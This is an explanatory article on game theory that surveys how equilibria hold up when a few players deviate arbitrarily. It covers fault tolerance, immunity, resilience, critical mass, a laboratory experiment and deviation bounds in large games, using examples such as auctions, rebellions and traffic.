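# Equilibria With a Few Arbitrary Players: How Much Harm They Can Do, and What This Means for Modelling Attackers

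## What can go wrong when a few players ignore the equilibrium?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on everyone's choices. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no participant can gain by being the only one to change. Economists use it to predict the outcomes of auctions, markets and votes, and computer scientists use it to design systems whose users have no reason to cheat.

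An equilibrium guarantees only that no player can gain by being the only one to depart from it. If three users out of a thousand do something else for their own reasons, the definition doesn't limit the harm to the other 997 or guarantee that following the equilibrium still makes sense for them. Economists and researchers in distributed computing (the study of many machines working together over a network) have both tried to fill this gap. Their work starts from a handful of definitions that look alike but guarantee different things.

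### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of n players, a set of strategies for each player, and a numerical payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. Higher payoffs are better. A strategy may involve chance, such as a coin toss between two actions, in which case the payoff means the average payoff. A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player. Game theorists usually write σ for a profile and uᵢ(σ) for what player i receives when everyone follows it. If the members of a group T switch to the strategies τ while everyone else stays with σ, the new profile is σ[T→τ].

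A strategy is a best response if no other strategy would pay that player more, holding fixed what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best response to the rest. That is, for every player i and every alternative strategy ρ,

uᵢ(σ[i→ρ]) ≤ uᵢ(σ).

An ε-Nash equilibrium is slightly looser than a Nash equilibrium and requires only that no player can gain more than ε by switching alone. A dominant strategy meets a far stricter standard, since it is a best response to anything the others might do.

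Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, has a small example. Each of n players picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, each receives 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two receive 2 and the rest get nothing. In every other case everybody gets nothing. All picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches to 1 alone drops from 1 to 0. (If the lone switcher received 1.05 instead, all-0 would no longer be an exact equilibrium, but it would still be a 0.05-Nash equilibrium.)

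Now suppose that one player picks 1 regardless. In a game with a hundred players, the ninety-nine who keep playing 0 lose their whole payoff. Any one of them would then do better to switch to 1 and earn 2. Two players who see this in advance can also agree to switch together, doubling their payoff at everyone else's expense. The definition of Nash equilibrium does not rule out any of these problems.

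### Why a player might not follow the equilibrium

Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, starts with people who make mistakes. They have clear preferences that others know, but they fail to act on them, and Eliaz calls them faulty. He points out that the same formal treatment covers malicious agents who want to wreck a scheme, and also a minority whose preferences the majority does not know. One of his examples is the Israeli election between Ehud Barak and Ariel Sharon. By his account, Israeli Arab voters clearly preferred Barak but stayed home to punish him for mistreating them. They acted against their own interests if judged by their ranking of the two candidates, but that ranking leaves out their wish to punish Barak.

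Players who ignore the equilibrium can also help others, as some did on file-sharing networks. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, observe that Gnutella users could download files whether or not they offered any, while sharing used up bandwidth and risked a lawsuit. A self-interested user should therefore have shared nothing, and the studies they cite found that almost 70 per cent of users did not share. But nearly half of all responses came from the top 1 per cent of hosts. Perhaps those people enjoyed supplying everybody else. Faulty computers and bad network links can also produce strange behaviour that nobody intended. A 2011 survey with the same main title, by Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern, adds saboteurs, who attack a service out of concern for copyright or for pleasure.

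Even a rational opponent with ordinary preferences may defect, for example because of outside bribes or threats, or to build a reputation for later games (Kalai, 2020, *Viable Nash Equilibria*). Kalai considers it impractical for a player to list every such worry about every opponent and assign each a probability. The definitions in this field mostly avoid this problem by limiting the number of deviators and allowing them to do anything, without assigning probabilities to misbehaviour.

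Computer scientists call such an unrestricted participant Byzantine. The word comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which recast a problem about unreliable computers as a story about generals who must reach a common decision although some of them may be traitors. In *Byzantine Game Theory* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025), a Byzantine party may depart from the intended behaviour in any way, and the remaining parties are "honest", meaning that they follow the protocol.

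Games differ from computing on that last assumption. As Eliaz remarks, an engineer can program the processors that work properly, but people need a reason to comply. So when a game has arbitrary players, we have to consider both the damage they do and whether the other players still want to follow the plan.

### Three separate guarantees

Fault tolerance concerns the incentives of the players who have not deviated. A profile σ is t-fault-tolerant, a notion that goes back to Eliaz, if for every group T of at most t players, every joint strategy τ that the group might use, every player i outside T, and every alternative strategy ρ for i,

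uᵢ(σ[T→τ]) ≥ uᵢ(σ[T→τ, i→ρ]).

The group T behaves the same way on both sides, and only i's choice varies. The condition is Nash equilibrium when t = 0 and requires each player's strategy to be dominant when t = n − 1.

The order of the quantifiers matters because σ is fixed before T and τ. Player i must choose one strategy that is optimal against every possible group and every possible form of misbehaviour, without knowing which is real. If i could choose after seeing T and τ, every finite game would satisfy the condition, because a best response always exists.

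Chance moves come last in this order, and a puzzle from Constantinescu and Wattenhofer shows why that helps. Four boxes hold prizes worth 8, 7, 5 and 4. An adversary who knows the contestant's strategy empties one box, and the contestant may open one. A contestant who simply names a box is guaranteed nothing, since the adversary will empty that one. If the contestant instead opens the three most valuable boxes with probabilities 35/131, 40/131 and 56/131, and never opens the last, the average winnings are at least 4.27 whichever box is empty. The adversary may know these probabilities but must act before the draw. Similarly, arbitrary players in a simultaneous game may know σ in full, but they must act without knowing the outcomes of the other players' random choices.

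Immunity concerns the welfare of bystanders. Abraham and colleagues introduced it in 2006. A profile is t-immune if for every group T of at most t players, every joint strategy τ of that group, and every player i outside it,

uᵢ(σ[T→τ]) ≥ uᵢ(σ).

In an (ε,t)-immune profile, the bystander may lose up to ε, so the right-hand side becomes uᵢ(σ) − ε. Here i's strategy is the same on both sides of the inequality, while the behaviour of T changes. The condition does not compare i's strategy with any alternative, so it has no bearing on what i should do. Immunity limits only bystanders' losses, so the deviators may make them better off.

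Resilience concerns the gains of the deviators themselves. A profile is k-resilient if for every coalition K of at most k players, every joint strategy τ of the coalition, and every member i of it,

uᵢ(σ[K→τ]) ≤ uᵢ(σ).

With k = 1 this is Nash equilibrium. A weaker condition, which goes back to Robert Aumann in 1959, requires only that at least one member of the coalition fails to gain. Later papers often reserve "k-resilient" for this weaker condition and call the one in the formula "strongly k-resilient". Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, explain that the stronger condition is useful because one player may have hijacked several machines in a network, or may threaten or pay partners to go along at a loss. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) adds that on the internet, and in blockchains in particular,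 one person can maintain several identities and will care about their total payoff. If no identity can gain, that total cannot rise, whereas the weaker condition lets it rise as long as one identity fails to gain.

Coalition members can also share private information, as in a four-player example from the 2007 paper. One player can pass for a sure payoff of 1, or guess another player's private bit, gaining 5 if right and losing 5 if wrong. On her own she passes, because a blind guess is worth 0 on average. If the player who holds the bit tells her what it is, she guesses correctly and gains 5. A profile that looks resilient when coalition members can only agree on a plan may therefore fail once they can exchange information, and Abraham and colleagues include that exchange in their definitions.

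### Where the guarantees come apart

Halpern describes n people at a bargaining table. If they all stay, each gets 2. Anyone who leaves gets 1, and anyone who stays when someone else has left gets 0. Everyone staying is resilient to coalitions of any size, because 2 is the highest payoff in the game. But if one person leaves, each of the others gets 0 instead of 2. With 100 players, the person who leaves loses 1 and the other 99 lose 198 in total. The equilibrium also fails fault tolerance, because a player who knew that someone else was about to leave would leave too, and get 1 instead of 0.

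Everyone leaving is another equilibrium of the same game, and it is much more robust. A player who leaves gets 1 whatever the others do, so nobody can hurt the players who follow this profile. Leaving is optimal as long as at least one other player leaves, so only all the players acting together could do better. However, each player gets only half of what they would get if everyone stayed.

Examples of immunity without fault tolerance are just as easy to construct. Suppose that action A always gives a payoff of 1, while action B gives 2 if at least one other player also picks B and 0 otherwise. If everyone picks A, deviators cannot lower anyone else's payoff, so all-A is t-immune for every t. But if one player switches to B, a second player who expects this can get 2 by switching too, so all-A is not even 1-fault-tolerant. The players who stay at A still receive 1, so this failure matters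 for predicting behaviour but not for protecting payoffs.

The reverse case is more worrying. Suppose each player in a workshop either works or smashes things. Working gives a player 1. Smashing gives the smasher nothing and lowers every other player's payoff by 5. If s of the others are smashing, a worker gets 1 − 5s and a smasher gets −5s. Working is always better by 1, so it is a dominant strategy, and all-work is fault-tolerant against any number of deviators. No coalition can gain by leaving it either. Yet a single smasher lowers each worker's payoff from 1 to −4, and two smashers lower it to −9.

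For a game with n players, where n is at least 3, the largest number of deviators that each profile withstands is as follows.

| Profile | Fault-tolerant up to t = | Immune up to t = | Resilient up to k = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks 0 (the 0/1 game) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone stays at the table | 0 | 0 | n |
| Everyone leaves the table | n − 2 | n − 1 | n − 1 |
| Everyone picks A | 0 | n − 1 | 1 |
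| Everyone works | n − 1 | 0 | n |

In any game, adding to player i's payoff an amount that depends only on what the other players do leaves her best responses unchanged, because the amount cancels when she compares two of her own strategies. The Nash equilibria, the dominant strategies and the degree of fault tolerance therefore stay the same, while the harm that others can do to her can take any value. This is why the workshop can be both so stable and so dangerous. The added amount there is −5s, and replacing the 5 with five million would not change anyone's incentives. Kalai rates equilibria by how many defectors they can sustain, and a dominant-strategy equilibrium gets the best possible score on his index. That is correct as a measure of incentives, but a player who knows that her strategy is dominant can conclude only that she should play it, not how much the others can take from her.

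Part of the damage at the bargaining table comes from negotiators not knowing in time that someone has left, since a negotiator who saw the first person get up could walk out too and lose 1 rather than 2. A warning would not help in the workshop, where a victim loses 5 whatever they do. A fine would not help much either, at least against a smasher who ignores payoffs. Changing the game to make smashing less destructive would help.

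### Robustness, in two versions

Designers of real protocols face coalitions and arbitrary players at the same time. Abraham and colleagues proposed (k,t)-robustness in 2006 to deal with both, but the term has since taken on more than one meaning.

In the simple version, a profile is (k,t)-robust if it is both k-resilient and t-immune. Halpern uses this wording in his informal overview, and *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) uses it formally, with an extra number r for the loss that bystanders may suffer. The two conditions are tested separately, so resilience assumes that everyone outside the coalition conforms, and immunity assumes that everyone outside the group of arbitrary players does.

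The fuller version appears in Abraham and colleagues and again, for networks in which messages can suffer arbitrary delays, in Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*. It keeps immunity and requires in addition that resilience survive whatever the arbitrary players do. In its strong form, for all groups K and T with no member in common, of at most k and t players, for all strategies τ of T and φ of K, and for every i in K,

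uᵢ(σ[T→τ, K→φ]) ≤ uᵢ(σ[T→τ]).

If K is a single player, this is the inequality for fault tolerance, so for any k of at least 1 the fuller version contains all three guarantees, while the simple version contains only two. In the A/B game, All-A is 1-resilient and 1-immune, which makes it (1,1)-robust in the simple sense, but it fails the fuller test because one arbitrary B gives another player a reason to switch. The 2011 survey by Abraham and colleagues describes the advantage of the fuller version as a guarantee of no regrets, meaning that the k players would not second-guess their choice even if they learned who the Byzantine players were and what they were doing. Halpern notes that such equilibria do not exist in general, except when k = 1 and t = 0, which is Nash equilibrium. A trusted mediator can sometimes make them possible.

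The original formal definition matches neither version. Abraham and colleagues wrote down the inequality for K and T in 2006 but did not include immunity as a separate condition. They treated a t-immune profile as the case k = 0, but the coalition is then empty, so the inequality applies to nobody and every profile passes. A larger k does not fix this. All-work in the workshop satisfies the 2006 inequality for every k and t because no coalition does better by smashing, yet one smasher still lowers everyone else's payoff by 5.

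Later papers can easily repeat this mistake. *Gamu Blue* (2024), a paper on a practical tool for equilibria of this kind, restates the 2006 inequality and interprets it to mean that Byzantine players "cannot harm the other players". The workshop is a counterexample to this reading. The 2007 paper had already fixed this by requiring immunity explicitly. The older inequality is still used, which is harmless when authors secure the missing protection in some other way. *SNARE* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh, 2026) adopts it, with an allowance of ε, for a protocol by which the machines in a network agree on a single value. The paper separately requires the protocol to produce agreement when f of the machines are Byzantine and no rational player deviates.

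## How many defectors can an equilibrium tolerate before players should abandon it?

A player who suspects that others will ignore the equilibrium needs to know how many must do so before she should ignore it too. Eliaz introduced fault tolerance, which measures this number, to help a planner who must write the rules of a game without knowing which participants will play it badly. *Beyond Dominance and Nash* (Kalai and Kalai, 2023) uses the same idea as a scale for ranking equilibria in general.

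### A planner who cannot tell who is faulty

Eliaz works in implementation theory, the branch of economics that studies which goals a planner can reach by setting up a game and letting people play it in their own interest. The planner starts from a choice rule, which lists the acceptable outcomes for every possible combination of the participants' preferences. For example, a rule might give an apartment to whoever values it most. The participants know one another's preferences but the planner does not, so the planner has to use the game to get this information from them.

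In Eliaz's version, up to k of the n participants may be faulty. Everyone knows the bound k, but neither the planner nor the other participants know who the faulty ones are, how many there are, or what they will do. (This k is the t in the definition of fault tolerance, not the coalition size in k-resilience.) The planner therefore looks for a k-fault-tolerant equilibrium, a condition that strengthens from Nash equilibrium at k = 0 to dominance at k = n − 1. The planner doesn't have to know what the participants believe about each other's faults, because each participant's equilibrium strategy is optimal under any belief consistent with the bound.

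Good incentives alone, however, do not guarantee the planner an acceptable outcome. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, so truthful bidding is fault-tolerant for every k. But a single faulty bidder who bids more than anyone's true value will take the good from the person who values it most. Eliaz therefore also requires that every outcome the game can reach when up to k players depart from the equilibrium be acceptable under the choice rule.

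Abraham and colleagues remark that Eliaz's notion has no counterpart to immunity. That is true of the equilibrium, but the requirement on outcomes provides some of the same protection. If the choice rule allows only one outcome for each combination of preferences, the faulty players cannot change the outcome, so nobody else's payoff can fall. If the rule allows several outcomes, the faulty players may be able to switch from one to another, which may lower a non-faulty player's payoff.

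### When the planner can succeed

Eliaz proves that a planner can meet both demands for any choice rule that satisfies k-monotonicity and no veto power, if there are at least three players and k is less than n/2 − 1. This bound on k means that all the faulty players plus one reliable player still make up less than half of the group. With ten players, the planner can allow for up to three faulty ones.

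No veto power is the simpler condition. It requires the rule to accept any outcome that at least n − 1 players rank first, so one player cannot block what everyone else likes best.

Monotonicity limits when a rule can accept an outcome under one set of preferences and drop it under another. The ordinary condition, which Eric Maskin introduced for games without faulty players, requires that some player used to like the dropped outcome at least as much as some alternative b and now prefers b. Under k-monotonicity, at least k other players must also have originally liked the dropped outcome at least as much as b.

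A three-voter example from Eliaz satisfies ordinary monotonicity but not 1-monotonicity. The rule accepts any option that at least one voter ranks first. Voter 1 prefers a to b, voters 2 and 3 prefer b to a, and all three rank c last, so the rule accepts a and b. If voter 1 switches to preferring b, the rule no longer accepts a. Voter 1's change of mind is enough for ordinary monotonicity, but 1-monotonicity fails because no other voter had ranked a above b.

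The apartment example shows why the extra people matter. Suppose each of ten participants most wants the apartment for themselves, next wants it to go to the person who values it most, and would rather it stay empty than go to anyone else. In Eliaz's game, everyone names a person. With k = 3, anyone named by at least seven participants gets the apartment. If exactly six agree, their choice still wins unless the other four all name the same person from outside those four. If the answers are more scattered, the planner usually keeps the apartment.

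Suppose Ben values the apartment most. If all ten players name him, three faulty players cannot change the result, since seven votes remain. A fourth player could help them give the apartment to someone else, but not to himself, and he would rather Ben have it than any other neighbour. If all ten name Ann instead and three of them switch to Ben, a fourth does better by joining them. Naming Ann is therefore not optimal against every possible fault, so the profile is not 3-fault-tolerant. The rules let a group of four change the result because, with at most three faulty players, at least one of the four must be reliable.

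The mechanism in Eliaz's general proof is similar but more abstract. Each player reports everybody's preferences, an outcome and a whole number. When the reports disagree too much, the player who reported the highest number picks the outcome.

Eliaz admits that the guarantee has two weak spots, and the apartment game has both. All ten naming Ann is still a Nash equilibrium, since one player objecting alone changes nothing. If everyone is reliable and trusts the others to be, they can get stuck there. Eliaz answers that players would need to know what the others believe about faults to keep playing such an equilibrium, so they may prefer one that works under any belief. This gives some reason to hope that they will, but doesn't prove it.

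The other weakness is sensitivity to k. Suppose the rules still allow for three faulty players but everyone knows there are at most two. Two faulty players and one reliable one cannot overturn Ann's seven remaining votes, so naming Ann becomes a 2-fault-tolerant equilibrium. A planner who overestimates the number of faulty players can end up giving the apartment to the wrong person.

Some goals are out of reach even for small k. A dictatorial choice rule, which always follows one player's wishes, works with reliable players but not if even one may be faulty. *Safe implementation* (Gavan and Penta, 2025) lets the planner accept a wider set of outcomes after up to k deviations, but even modest goals can remain impossible. Suppose the planner wants only to spare everyone their worst outcome. If there are no more outcomes than participants, and any combination of preferences may occur, then in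 some cases every outcome is somebody's worst and no game can achieve the goal. Safety also limits the punishments the planner can use to keep players honest, because a deviation can trigger a punishment and the resulting outcome must also be acceptable.

### Critical mass

Kalai and Kalai count the players who stick to a profile instead of those who leave it. The critical mass of a profile is the smallest number m such that, whenever at least m players follow the profile, following it is a best response for each of them, whatever the rest do. If Cₘ stands for the set of profiles with critical mass m or less, then

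C₁ ⊆ C₂ ⊆ … ⊆ Cₙ,

where C₁ contains the dominant-strategy equilibria and Cₙ contains all the Nash equilibria. With more than two players there are n − 2 further levels in between.

If a profile has critical mass m, the remaining players have no reason to deviate as long as at most n − m players defect. The profile is therefore t-fault-tolerant in Eliaz's sense exactly when t is at most n − m. In the bargaining game, for example, the profile in which everyone leaves has critical mass 2, so it tolerates n − 2 defectors.

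An ordinary auction can also have a nearly dominant equilibrium. Suppose a government is selling an oilfield that several companies know to be worth $7.4 billion. They submit sealed bids in whole billions, and the winner pays its own bid. If at least one rival bids 7, a company can do no better than bid 7, because a lower bid wins nothing and a winning bid of 8 or more loses money. But if all the rivals bid 2, bidding 3 would be more profitable. The equilibrium in which everyone bids 7 therefore has critical mass 2, and Kalai and Kalai describe such an equilibrium as nearly dominant. The government can expect at least $7 billion even if all but two of the bidders are faulty.

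Kalai's earlier defection index, D, is the smallest number of defectors that gives somebody a reason to abandon the equilibrium, so for a Nash equilibrium it is one higher than the number tolerated. (He sets D = n for dominant-strategy equilibria.) Kalai equates D with the level of resilience in Abraham and colleagues' work, but under their definition of k-resilience the two can differ in both directions, because D depends on whether a single player should switch given what the others do, not on whether a group would profit from a joint plan. Everyone staying at the bargaining table withstands coalitions of any size, yet D is only 1 because a single departure gives someone else a reason to leave. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection has the highest possible D because each of the two players does better by defecting whatever the other does. But if both get 1 by defecting and 3 by cooperating,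 they gain by switching together.

The count also helps explain why some habits persist. In one of Kalai's examples, 200 million people each want to speak the same language as as many others as they can. Everyone speaking English is an equilibrium, and about 100 million people would have to abandon it before anyone else had a reason to follow. Everyone speaking Swahili would be just as stable, but about 100 million people would have to commit to Swahili before the rest had a reason to switch. By contrast, if a new communication network costs each subscriber $9.99 and is worth $1 to her for every other subscriber, only ten people have to join to make joining optimal for everyone else.

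### Rebels and chip makers

Two Nash equilibria of the same game can have very different critical masses. Kalai and Kalai imagine 100,000 citizens who each choose whether to rebel or acquiesce. A citizen who acquiesces gets a payoff of 0. The government jails one randomly chosen rebel for a day, and that rebel gets −1 while every other rebel gets 2.

A lone rebel goes to jail for certain, so full acquiescence is an equilibrium. With two rebels, each has an even chance of jail and an average payoff of 0.5, which beats acquiescing. Full rebellion has critical mass 2 because once one citizen rebels, every other citizen does best to join, no matter what the rest do. Full acquiescence has critical mass 100,000 because a single rebel gives everyone else a reason to rebel.

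Now suppose that the government arrests up to 100 random rebels and jails each for a year, at a payoff of −365. With r rebels, where r is at least 100, the average payoff is (−365 × 100 + 2(r − 100))/r. Rebelling is at least as good as acquiescing if

−36,500 + 2(r − 100) ≥ 0,

which gives r ≥ 18,350. The critical mass of full rebellion rises from 2 to 18,350. The harsher policy also makes acquiescence much more stable, since a citizen can now see 18,349 others rebel and still have no reason to join them.

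Economists already had many tests for sorting good Nash equilibria from bad ones, called refinements, such as whether the equilibrium survives very rare mistakes or whether a coalition can profit by leaving it. In another example from Kalai and Kalai, one company produces computer chips of type H or type S and prefers H. Each of its customers gets 1 for choosing the same type as the producer and −1 otherwise. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose H, and it passes all the standard tests that Kalai and Kalai list. Yet it tolerates no defectors, because if the producer switches to S, perhaps under political pressure that the game leaves out, every customer is stuck with the wrong chip and wishes they had chosen S.

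The refinements miss this because the producer has no motive to switch and the mistakes they consider are vanishingly unlikely. Fault tolerance instead allows one player to do anything with certainty. With three producers and customers who want to match the majority, the equilibrium can tolerate one defector rather than none. The extra producers help even though everybody already knows what the producers prefer.

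Equilibria that rely on chance are often just as fragile. Suppose that three sellers each toss a fair coin to choose between two markets, and that a seller earns more when fewer others turn up. If one seller favours the first market even slightly and another keeps tossing a fair coin, the third should always choose the second market. This fragility matters for existence because Nash's fixed-point theorem often guarantees an equilibrium only in randomised strategies, and guarantees only a critical mass of n or less.

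### Why count players at all?

Kalai and Kalai show that the number of defectors is the only measure that satisfies three conditions. They treat an equilibrium concept as any rule that picks out certain strategy profiles in every n-player game.

The first condition is best-response monotonicity. If a concept accepts a profile and one player's payoffs then change, the concept must still accept the profile as long as her strategy remains a best response in every situation where it was one before, and perhaps in more. The sure-thing principle requires that a concept that accepts a profile in two games with the same strategies also accept it when a coin toss, fair or biased, decides which game is played. Finally, anonymity means that the names of players and the labels of strategies don't matter, and that adding a duplicate of an existing strategy changes nothing important.

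Each Cₘ satisfies these conditions. Its definition depends only on when strategies are best responses and on how many players conform, and a strategy that is a best response in two games is also a best response in their average. It is harder to show that the only other concepts satisfying them are the trivial ones, which accept no profile or every profile.

The proof takes any concept that meets the conditions and considers the most fragile profile it accepts across all games. Suppose that profile has critical mass m, with m at least 2. Some player must then have a reason to leave in a situation where exactly m − 2 of the others conform. The proof changes every payoff to zero, except for a reward of 1 to this player for leaving in that one situation. Every player's strategy is now a best response at least as often as before, so the concept must still accept the profile.

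By anonymity, the concept must also accept the profile when the players swap roles. The sure-thing principle allows averaging over all the swaps, which produces a game in which every player has a reason to leave when exactly m − 2 others conform. Relabelling strategies extends the argument to every smaller number of conformers. Averaging again gives a game in which every player has a reason to leave whenever m − 2 or fewer others conform.

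Those incentives are the same as in a stag hunt, a game in which hunting pays 1 if at least m players hunt and −1 if fewer do, while staying at home pays 0. In any other game, a profile with critical mass m or less is a best response in at least all the situations corresponding to those where hunting is a best response. Best-response monotonicity then requires the concept to accept that profile too. By the choice of m, the concept accepts nothing more fragile, so it must be Cₘ.

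The theorem relies heavily on best-response monotonicity, which is also its most debatable condition. The condition ignores how much a player gains or loses. Even ε-Nash equilibrium fails it, because that concept depends on whether a gain exceeds ε. Immunity fails it too, because smashing in the workshop can become more harmful without changing anyone's best responses. The theorem therefore supports the count only as a measure of incentives.

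### What people do in the laboratory

In *Viable Nash Equilibria: An Experiment*, Kim, Min and Wooders (2024) tested whether critical mass predicts behaviour. They recruited 150 people through the University of Mannheim's laboratory to play a game much like the stag hunt online. In the main version, twenty players each chose whether to participate. Anyone who did received €8 if the number participating exceeded an announced threshold and nothing otherwise, while anyone who stayed out had a 50 per cent chance of €8. Each group played with thresholds of 4, 8, 12 and 16, in varying order, and was not told the results between rounds.

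At each threshold, it is an equilibrium for everyone to participate, and the critical mass of that equilibrium is the threshold plus one. As the threshold rose, participation fell from 95 per cent to 90, then 72, then 43. At the highest threshold, fewer than nine people per group joined on average, but success required seventeen.

One other version halved the group size and the thresholds, and another raised to 75 per cent the chance of winning €8 by staying out. The table shows the share of people who participated.

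| Version | Threshold at 20% of group | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 players, 50% chance outside | 95% | 90% | 72% | 43% |
| 10 players, 50% chance outside | 97% | 93% | 70% | 37% |
| 20 players, 75% chance outside | 98% | 82% | 50% | 29% |

Critical mass predicted participation well when only the threshold changed, but it did not account for group size. A threshold of 8 means a critical mass of 9 in either group, yet 90 per cent participated in groups of twenty and only 37 per cent in groups of ten. Fault tolerance fits this difference better, since the larger group can lose eleven participants and the smaller group only one. The threshold as a share of the group predicted behaviour better than the threshold alone.

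Neither count can explain the effect of the outside option. Raising its value left the critical mass unchanged, but at a threshold of 12 it cut participation from 72 to 50 per cent. The players seem to have weighed the chance of success against what they could get elsewhere, which is sensible. The experiment had no arbitrary players, and its software selected "participate" by default. Its results show whether people trust one another to join in, but are only indirect evidence of how they would respond to an attack.

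### The size of gains and losses

Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that their ranking ignores how much players stand to gain or lose. They compare two games with identical best responses. In one, a player who follows the equilibrium risks a tiny loss for the chance of an enormous gain, and in the other she risks an enormous loss for a tiny gain. Both games have the same critical mass, although playing safe is much more tempting in the second.

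Kalai had already called this a severe limitation, illustrating it with 36 suspects whom the police question separately. If nobody confesses, all go free. If anyone does, those who confessed serve three years and the others serve ten. Silence tolerates no defectors, because a suspect who expects one confession should confess too and save seven years. Silence would still tolerate no defectors if confessing took only one hour off the ten-year sentence, even though a suspect would then have very little reason to confess.

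Who defects can matter as much as the stakes. Kalai compares two networks. In the first, everyone depends on one central player. The second is well connected except for one outlying member, who depends on a single contact. One defection can upset either equilibrium, so both get the same score. But that defection may ruin the choices of all the other players in the first network, while in the second it may affect only the outlying member.

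Approximate fault tolerance in large games allows players to ignore gains smaller than some ε, which would let them ignore the one-hour discount. It would still not account for the ten years in prison that everyone who stayed silent gets when one player confesses.

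## How much can a few arbitrary players change payoffs in a large game?

One confession among Kalai's 36 suspects adds ten years to the sentence of everyone who stays silent, but one extra car on a road that already carries 10,000 barely affects the other drivers. To limit the harm that a few arbitrary players can do, we first need to know how much one can do. Game theorists measure this with the game's Lipschitz constant, δ, which is the largest change in any player's payoff that a single opponent can cause by switching action while everyone else's action stays the same. For the suspects, δ is ten years. For the workshop, where each smasher lowers every other player's payoff by 5, δ is 5.

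### One deviator at a time

Suppose that t players abandon a profile σ, and imagine them switching one after another. Each switch moves a bystander's payoff by at most δ, so t switches move it by at most tδ:

|uᵢ(σ[T→τ]) − uᵢ(σ)| ≤ tδ.

The limit also holds for randomised strategies, because it holds for every outcome of the randomisation and therefore on average. Every profile is therefore (tδ,t)-immune, whether or not it is an equilibrium.

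The same step limits how tempted the remaining players can be to leave. If σ is a Nash equilibrium and player i considers another strategy ρ, then

uᵢ(σ[T→τ, i→ρ]) ≤ uᵢ(σ[i→ρ]) + tδ ≤ uᵢ(σ) + tδ ≤ uᵢ(σ[T→τ]) + 2tδ.

The first and last steps use the limit on what t deviators can do, and the middle step uses the fact that σ is an equilibrium. Player i can therefore gain at most 2tδ by switching from her equilibrium strategy. The factor of 2 arises because the deviators can make her current strategy worse and the alternative better at the same time.

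Some games reach both limits. Suppose 1,001 drivers choose between two roads, and each driver's payoff is 1 minus the fraction of the other drivers on the same road, so δ is 0.001. It is an equilibrium for 501 drivers to take road A and 500 to take road B. A driver on A then gets 0.5 and would get the same on B, because the other 1,000 drivers are split evenly. If t = 50 drivers arbitrarily move from B to A, her payoff on A falls to 0.45 and she would get 0.55 on B. She has lost 0.05, which is tδ, and could gain 0.10 by switching, which is 2tδ.

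In many games the temptation is smaller than this. *Lipschitz games* (Azrieli and Shmaya, 2011) defines a second number, η, which measures how much one opponent can change a player's incentives. It is the most that one opponent's switch can change the difference between the payoffs of two of the player's own actions. After t others deviate from an equilibrium, a player can gain at most tη by leaving it too, and η is never more than 2δ. In the workshop δ is 5 but η is 0, because smashing never changes anyone else's incentives.

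A small δ also limits what a coalition can gain. A member of a coalition of k players cannot gain by switching alone, and her k − 1 partners can add at most (k − 1)δ to her payoff. So when δ is small, every equilibrium is approximately immune, fault-tolerant and resilient, although in general an equilibrium can have some of these properties without the others.

Whether size helps depends on how fast δ shrinks as the game grows. Suppose that δ = λ/n for some fixed number λ. Then t arbitrary players cost a bystander at most λt/n, which stays within ε as long as

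t/n ≤ ε/λ.

With λ = 1 and ε = 0.05, 5 per cent of the players can do anything without lowering anyone else's payoff by more than 0.05. In a game with a million players, that is 50,000 people. Keeping the gain from leaving the equilibrium below 0.05 requires a limit of 2.5 per cent, unless η is smaller than 2δ. If δ shrinks only as fast as 1/√n, the number of deviators allowed grows as √n, so their share of the population shrinks. If δ does not shrink at all, this argument does not show that adding players gives any protection.

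### The stay-home game

In *Large Games*, Gradwohl and Kalai (2021) illustrate these ideas with a game about social isolation in a pandemic. Each of n people stays home or goes out. Staying home gives a payoff of h, and going out gives 1 minus the fraction of the others who are out. In the symmetric equilibrium, everyone goes out with probability 1 − h, so both choices give an average payoff of h.

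With 1,001 people and h = 0.5, if each person tosses a fair coin to decide whether to go out, about 500 of the other 1,000 go out and both choices pay 0.5. If 50 people instead always go out, anyone else can expect 50 + 475 = 525 of the others to be out, so the payoff of going out falls to 0.475. Someone who still tosses a coin gets 0.4875 on average, a loss of 0.0125 compared with staying home. The general limit is tδ = 50/1,000 = 0.05.

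The actual loss is a quarter of the limit for two reasons. About half of the 50 deviators would have gone out anyway, so they add only about 25 people to the crowd. The person tossing the coin also stays home half the time, when the crowd cannot affect her.

The same game has another equilibrium, closer to the worst case, in which 501 particular people go out and the other 500 stay home. If 50 of those 500 go out as well, each of the original 501 sees 550 others and gets 0.45 instead of 0.5, losing the full 0.05. The people still at home lose nothing. So two equilibria of the same game can expose players to quite different losses, even when nearly the same number of people go out.

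The calculation assumes that the other players don't react. If they know about the 50 and each go out with probability 0.474 instead of 0.5, the expected crowd returns to 500 and both choices again give a payoff of 0.5. Reactions undo the harm in this game because crowds discourage people from going out. In a game where people want to follow the crowd, such as a bank run, reactions would increase the harm.

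### Every equilibrium, or at least one

Gradwohl and Reingold (2014), in *Fault tolerance in large games*, turned observations like these into general theorems. They call a game λ-continuous when, in the notation used here, δ is at most λ/n. In such games, every Nash equilibrium tolerates at least a fixed fraction of arbitrary players, which depends on λ and the accepted loss ε, as in the calculation above.

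Their second theorem concerns anonymous games, in which a player's payoff depends on her own action and on how many others take each action, but not on who they are. The stay-home game and elections are both anonymous. One player's switch may matter a great deal in such games, since a single vote can decide an election. Gradwohl and Reingold show that if the number of actions is fixed, an anonymous game has at least one approximate equilibrium that tolerates on the order of √n arbitrary players.

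The second guarantee is much weaker. With a million players, a fixed fraction might be 50,000, while the square root is 1,000. The guarantee also covers only some equilibrium, which may not be the one people are playing or would like to play.

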